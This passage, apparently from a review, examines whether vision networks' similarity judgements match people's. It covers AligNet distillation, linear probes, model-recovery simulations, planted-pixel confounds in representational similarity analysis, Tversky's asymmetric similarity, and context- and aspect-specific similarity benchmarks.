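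When learning from one example, students of the teacher that wasn't fitted to human judgements improved nearly as much as students of the fitted teacher. The fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, but usually by a small amount. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from human judgements, and the clearest practical gains come partly from weaker networks learning from a stronger one.

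The BREEDS tests measure whether a grouping carries over to new cases, which is closer to testing whether a network has a human-like concept. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every student on all four versions of this test. ViT-B, the classifier that had placed lizards near plants, now placed them near other animals. A network with random starting weights, trained only on the artificial triplets, did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four versions. But it classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly from one example per class, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Similarity judgements can teach a network broad groups without pretraining, but they can't replace the detail that a network learns in ordinary training.

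### Was the information present or missing?

For the two networks trained on captions, the linear map produced 95% of AligNet's gain on THINGS and essentially all of its gain on broad Levels triplets. The networks already contained the information but gave it too little weight. Memorising the THINGS objects can't explain this, because the same map raised SigLIP's rank correlation with people's arrangements of other images from 0.28 to 0.74. DINOv2 is a similar case, although it learned without labels or captions.

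By contrast, the final features of the label-trained vision transformers seem to lack part of what people use to judge similarity. A linear map took ViT-B less than halfway to its AligNet score, and plain distillation, which involves no human judgements, helped it more. Some of what ViT-B lacked was therefore knowledge that the teacher had acquired from images and captions. The human judgements added another 13 points on THINGS.

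ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same basic design and both learned from ImageNet photographs, but ViT-B was trained with labels and DINOv1 without them. With the linear map, DINOv1 reached 56.8% and ViT-B only 45.5%. The human groupings in DINOv1's features therefore didn't come from labels, and training with labels may even have removed some of these groupings from ViT-B's features. Label training doesn't always have this effect, since the label-trained ResNet-50 in the 2022 comparison did about as well as SimCLR with a linear probe.

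The evidence also doesn't establish that the information is missing. The linear map used only the final features, so the information could survive in earlier layers or in a form that no linear map can extract. The map's penalty may also have kept it from recovering some information that a less constrained map would. A high AligNet score can't show whether the information was already present, because the network that started from random weights, with no prior information, reached nearly the same agreement on THINGS.

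Results on fine triplets differed from those on broad ones. The linear map lowered agreement on fine triplets for five of the seven students, so the gains on these came from deeper retraining. For the label-trained networks, plain distillation already supplied most of those gains. The human judgements' contribution, measured as the difference between AligNet and plain distillation, was 8 to 19 points on broad triplets but 0 to 7 on fine ones. Even the smaller contribution is surprising, because no THINGS triplet contains two photographs of the same kind of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that it comes from combining people's broad groupings with the fine structure already in the teacher.

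The AligNet researchers also examined how the human judgements had changed similarities within categories. They trained one ViT-B with the teacher fitted to those judgements and another with the unfitted teacher, then picked 200 pairs of photographs, each from a single ImageNet category, for which the two students' similarities differed most. The student of the unfitted teacher seemed to separate photographs by colour or style, for example a colour picture from a black-and-white one. Forty-nine people rated how similar the pairs were in content. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the similarities in the fitted teacher's student and −0.12 with those in the other. The researchers had told the raters to ignore superficial features, which favours a network that does the same. The result therefore shows a shift from surface features towards content, but not a better match with how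 people compare pictures without such instructions.

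## What a high similarity score can and cannot prove

AligNet brought seven quite different networks fairly close to the ceiling on THINGS. But saying that a network has people's concepts is a much stronger claim than saying that its similarities match people's.

### Which network gave the answers?

Researchers can check a method by trying it on a case where they already know the answer. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan replaced the human participants with a network. If linear probes can identify which network is most like people, they should also be able to identify which network produced a set of answers.

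Avitan and Golan first fitted a linear probe for each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices in THINGS. They then chose one network as the source and used its fitted similarities to compute the probability of each answer to new triplets. They drew simulated answers from these probabilities, setting the randomness so that the answers were about as inconsistent as people's. Finally, they returned to the original features of all 20 networks, including the source, and fitted new probes to the simulated answers. The method succeeded if the source best predicted further answers about new images.

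Each network served as the source 30 times, giving 600 runs with each amount of data. Guessing would find the source in 5% of runs. The success rate was below 20% with a few thousand simulated answers and below 50% with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million answers, nearly as many as THINGS contains, it stayed below 80%. Adding ten more networks lowered it to about 70%.

An easier version of the test is more relevant to the question of labels. Avitan and Golan sorted the larger set of networks into supervised, unsupervised and image-text types, and checked only whether the winner was the same type as the source, which it was in 73.7% of runs. In the other 26.3%, a researcher would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what kind of training makes a network human-like.

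Fitting can hide a difference between two networks. Suppose one network represents a dog as (1, 0), a lizard as (1, 4) and a leaf as (0, 4), where the first number tracks being an animal and the second being green. Another network represents them as (4, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 1). If we measure similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, the lizard is most similar to the leaf in the first network and to the dog in the second. But a probe that multiplies the first network's animal number by 4 and divides its green number by 4 makes its representations identical to the second network's. If both networks can be adjusted this way, they can give the same answers, so we can't tell from any number of answers which network produced them.

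Real networks differ in more than their weighting, so the method does much better than chance, but its errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often predicted the answers best when another network had produced them, and four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers. This tended to happen to networks whose distances the original probe had changed a lot. Such a network's answers come to resemble those of a network close to people from the start, and it has to learn the whole change again from the simulated data. Differences in the number of features don't explain the errors, since cutting every network down to 500 features didn't help.

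Avitan and Golan then varied how much fitting they allowed, from none, to one weight per feature, to a full probe. More fitting made the networks better at predicting people's judgments but harder to tell apart. On the real THINGS data, several networks with a full probe came close to the ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

So the earlier finding that SimCLR caught up with the supervised ResNet-50 once both had a probe is poor evidence that the two are equally like people. Recovering the source model more reliably wouldn't settle the matter either, because in a real experiment the source is human vision, which isn't one of the candidate models.

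### Different features, matching tables

Another problem, besides fitting, is that two unrelated surface features can give matching similarities, as category and appearance did for the dog, cat, leaf and fern. One system might measure only how glossy an object looks, and another only how round it is. On a scale from 0 to 10, a balloon scores 9 for gloss and 10 for roundness, a light bulb 10 and 8, a dog 2 and 3, and a branch 1 and 1. In each system, the distance between two pictures is the difference between their scores.

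| Pair | Distance by gloss | Distance by roundness |
|---|---|---|
| balloon, light bulb | 1 | 2 |
| balloon, dog | 7 | 7 |
| balloon, branch | 8 | 9 |
| light bulb, dog | 8 | 5 |
| light bulb, branch | 9 | 7 |
| dog, branch | 1 | 2 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.88 because the glossy objects in this set happen to be round. If a sword (10 for gloss, 2 for roundness) replaces the light bulb and a ball of wool (2 for gloss, 9 for roundness) replaces the dog, the distances by gloss stay the same, but the correlation falls to −0.49.

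The pairing of gloss and shape comes from *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), which also reports the effect in real networks. The researchers trained one VGG-16 normally on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and another with a single pixel added to every picture in a position that indicated its class. They chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the normal network also had pixels far apart. The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was there and at about chance when it wasn't. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. When the positions didn't follow the normal network's distances, the score was much lower.

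They repeated this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a patch of 5 by 5 pixels instead of a single pixel. A network that used only the patch matched the similarities in these recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet did.

The standard benchmarks don't have telltale pixels added to their images, so these results prove only that a high score can arise this way. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their simulations can't show whether such cues explain any published result. But in ordinary photographs, a surface cue such as texture could have the same effect as the added pixels.

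Even without planted cues, a good correlation leaves plenty of room for disagreement. If two tables each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as

0.7 × 0.7 − √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)] = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02.

The review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes a study in which people's behaviour and brain responses had strikingly different similarity structures, yet both correlated strongly with the same kind of network.

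Low scores can mislead too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two small networks trained to compute a difficult feature of their inputs, whether a sum was odd or even, looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the inputs are symmetrical, representations that serve a task equally well can have quite different similarity tables.

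### How defenders of these comparisons reply

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* tested its RSA methods on data from known sources, including simulations with neural networks, and reports that they give valid results. This doesn't conflict with the pixel experiments, because a statistically sound method can establish that one network's distances match people's better than another's without revealing which features produced those distances.

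A more philosophical reply comes from holism, the view that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities. On this view, the gloss and roundness systems really do represent the balloon, bulb, dog and branch in nearly the same way. But they no longer do once the sword and the wool are added. A holist can therefore claim a shared representation only for a particular set of pictures, whereas a concept is supposed to extend to new ones.

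Researchers also disagree about whether networks are good models of human vision at all. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) answer critics led by Bowers. They argue that the failures of particular networks don't refute the whole approach, and that discoveries such as texture bias have led to better networks. They grant that studies with large numbers of natural images risk being inconclusive because they weren't designed to separate rival mechanisms, but consider them a necessary complement to controlled experiments. In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They object that the successes come from studies that don't rule out confounds, and cite a report that RSA scores drop sharply when researchers manipulate the images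 for theoretical reasons.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want tests on images for which competing explanations predict different results. Such tests don't always favour explanations based on surface appearance. The review of object recognition also describes a set of pictures that separated what things looked like from whether they were animate. Similarities in the networks followed animacy more than appearance, while similarities in a late region of the human visual cortex followed appearance more than animacy.

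### Nouns on both sides

Every picture in THINGS shows an object with an English name, and ImageNet's labels are also English nouns. Both collections mostly leave out things like a bank of fog, a half-demolished wall or a heap of mixed scraps. People and label-trained networks may therefore agree partly because both are tested on things that people have already sorted into kinds.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how far this could go. Suppose that the objects fall into ten equally large groups, such as animals, food and vehicles. In a random triplet, the chance that exactly two of the three objects share a group is about 27%. Suppose also that people pair those two 90% of the time. A system that knows only each object's group, and guesses on all other triplets, would match people on

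0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × ⅓ ≈ 49%

of triplets. The standard supervised ResNet-50 matched 50.9%. The real groups are neither equal nor so tidy, and the network certainly knows more than ten groups. But a score of around 50% doesn't require any knowledge of how one animal resembles another.

Dujmović and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an image set's category structure can produce a match. In a further experiment, they used pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. This time they placed the telltale pixels according to the category hierarchy, without using the brain data. Pixels for animate things were close together, and pixels for faces formed a tighter group within them. The resulting network matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained one did, while random pixel positions gave a lower score. Any cue that follows the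 category hierarchy could therefore produce the match. However, the comparison was with brain recordings, and no equivalent experiment seems to exist for the THINGS choices.

Other evidence suggests that nouns don't fully explain high similarity scores. In Mukherjee and Rogers' study, networks predicted people's judgements of abstract shapes that had no names, although those shapes also formed clusters. In Peterson and colleagues' ratings, VGG explained more of the variance among animals than among a mix of different kinds of object. If broad groups of nouns fully explained the scores, we would expect VGG to do better on the mixed set, even allowing for that set's less reliable ratings.

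### One human similarity or many?

All these comparisons assume that people have a stable set of similarities for a network to match. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features instead:

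s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features matters. The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those only a has and those only b has. Judgements become asymmetric if the features only a has, where a is the thing being compared, count for more than those only b has. Suppose the features North Korea and China share are worth 5, those only North Korea has are worth 2 and those only China has are worth 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, but China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

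People can judge x to be more similar to y than y is to x. Cosine similarity can't reproduce this asymmetry, because cos(x, y) always equals cos(y, x). The odd-one-out task can't reveal this failure, because it never asks people to compare in one direction only. A network could therefore reach the ceiling on THINGS without capturing the asymmetry at all.

Tversky also found that judged similarity depends on the alternatives offered. People asked which country was most like Austria tended to choose Sweden when the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when Norway replaced Poland. The options apparently drew attention to politics in the first case and to geography in the second.

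The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means nothing until one says in what respect. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied that comparing two things helps determine those respects. In their experiments, people saw different features in the same ambiguous figure depending on which other figure they compared it with. On this account, similarity is flexible, but psychologists can study and predict how it varies. Some of a picture's features are also settled only during the comparison, whereas a standard network computes its list of numbers for each picture separately.

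### Adding context and choosing the aspect

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tests a way to let a network's similarities shift. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a network might pair the two vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people paired the dog with the cart, since both pictures contain an animal. The method computes

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

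where xᵢ and xⱼ are the fitted features of two pictures and A_c is a table of weights computed from the context picture c. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each version matched.

| Network | Original features | Fitted, without context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
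| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, trained on labels | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context added 7 to 10 points in every case. With context, the original SigLIP did almost as well as the version retrained on human judgements, while the label-trained ViT remained far behind. This fits the earlier evidence that SigLIP mostly weights its information differently from people, and that ViT's final features lack some of that information.

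The gain probably overstates how much context matters in ordinary judgements. Participants saw one picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like the central one, rather than doing an odd-one-out task. The researchers turned each response into six triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with each rejected one, and used the central picture as context. A model without context was therefore not given the picture that people were comparing the others with. The conversion also assumes that the two chosen pictures resemble each other, which participants never judged. And since swapping i and j leaves the result unchanged, the method captures Tversky's point about context but not his point about asymmetry.

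In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) instead told people which aspect to compare. They generated about 24,000 triplets of images and asked people to pick the odd one out, either overall or by a named aspect such as colour, pose or background. Five people judged each combination of triplet and aspect, for a total of just over a million votes. A metric with one fixed distance must give the same answer for every aspect of a triplet, so it will be wrong on some whenever people's answers differ between aspects.

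LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could read the aspect, reached 58.4%, the best result for an existing model. Wang and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on their data, which raised agreement to 64.7%. Two randomly chosen people agreed 67.5% of the time, though as with BAPPS, a model that always picked the majority's answer could beat that figure. The trained model was still 10 points short of the human figure on pictures from 17 image-processing programs that it had not trained on.

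The trained model doesn't fully separate one aspect from another. When prompted to compare only the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to pictures of other pairs of ducks than to pictures of pairs of other things. People can ignore the kind of object when they count, and a model that can't do so has not quite learned to compare images by number.

### What a convincing test would need

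A convincing test would first specify which aspect of similarity it measures, since a network can match people's judgments about colour but not about the type of object. It would also use pictures for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Golan and colleagues recommend "controversial stimuli", images chosen because two models disagree about them. If two networks give the same answer on 90% of random triplets, only one human answer in ten helps to tell them apart, but every answer helps if researchers select the triplets on which the networks disagree. Some of these pictures should show things without an obvious name.

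Researchers would have to do any fitting before the test, on different kinds of pictures, so that a probe can't learn to remove the disagreement. They could also simulate the experiment beforehand, as Avitan and Golan did, to check that the planned number of answers is enough to identify a known source. To isolate the effect of labels, the most informative triplets would be ones like the dog, the lizard and the leaf, where networks that differ only in their labels choose a different odd one out.
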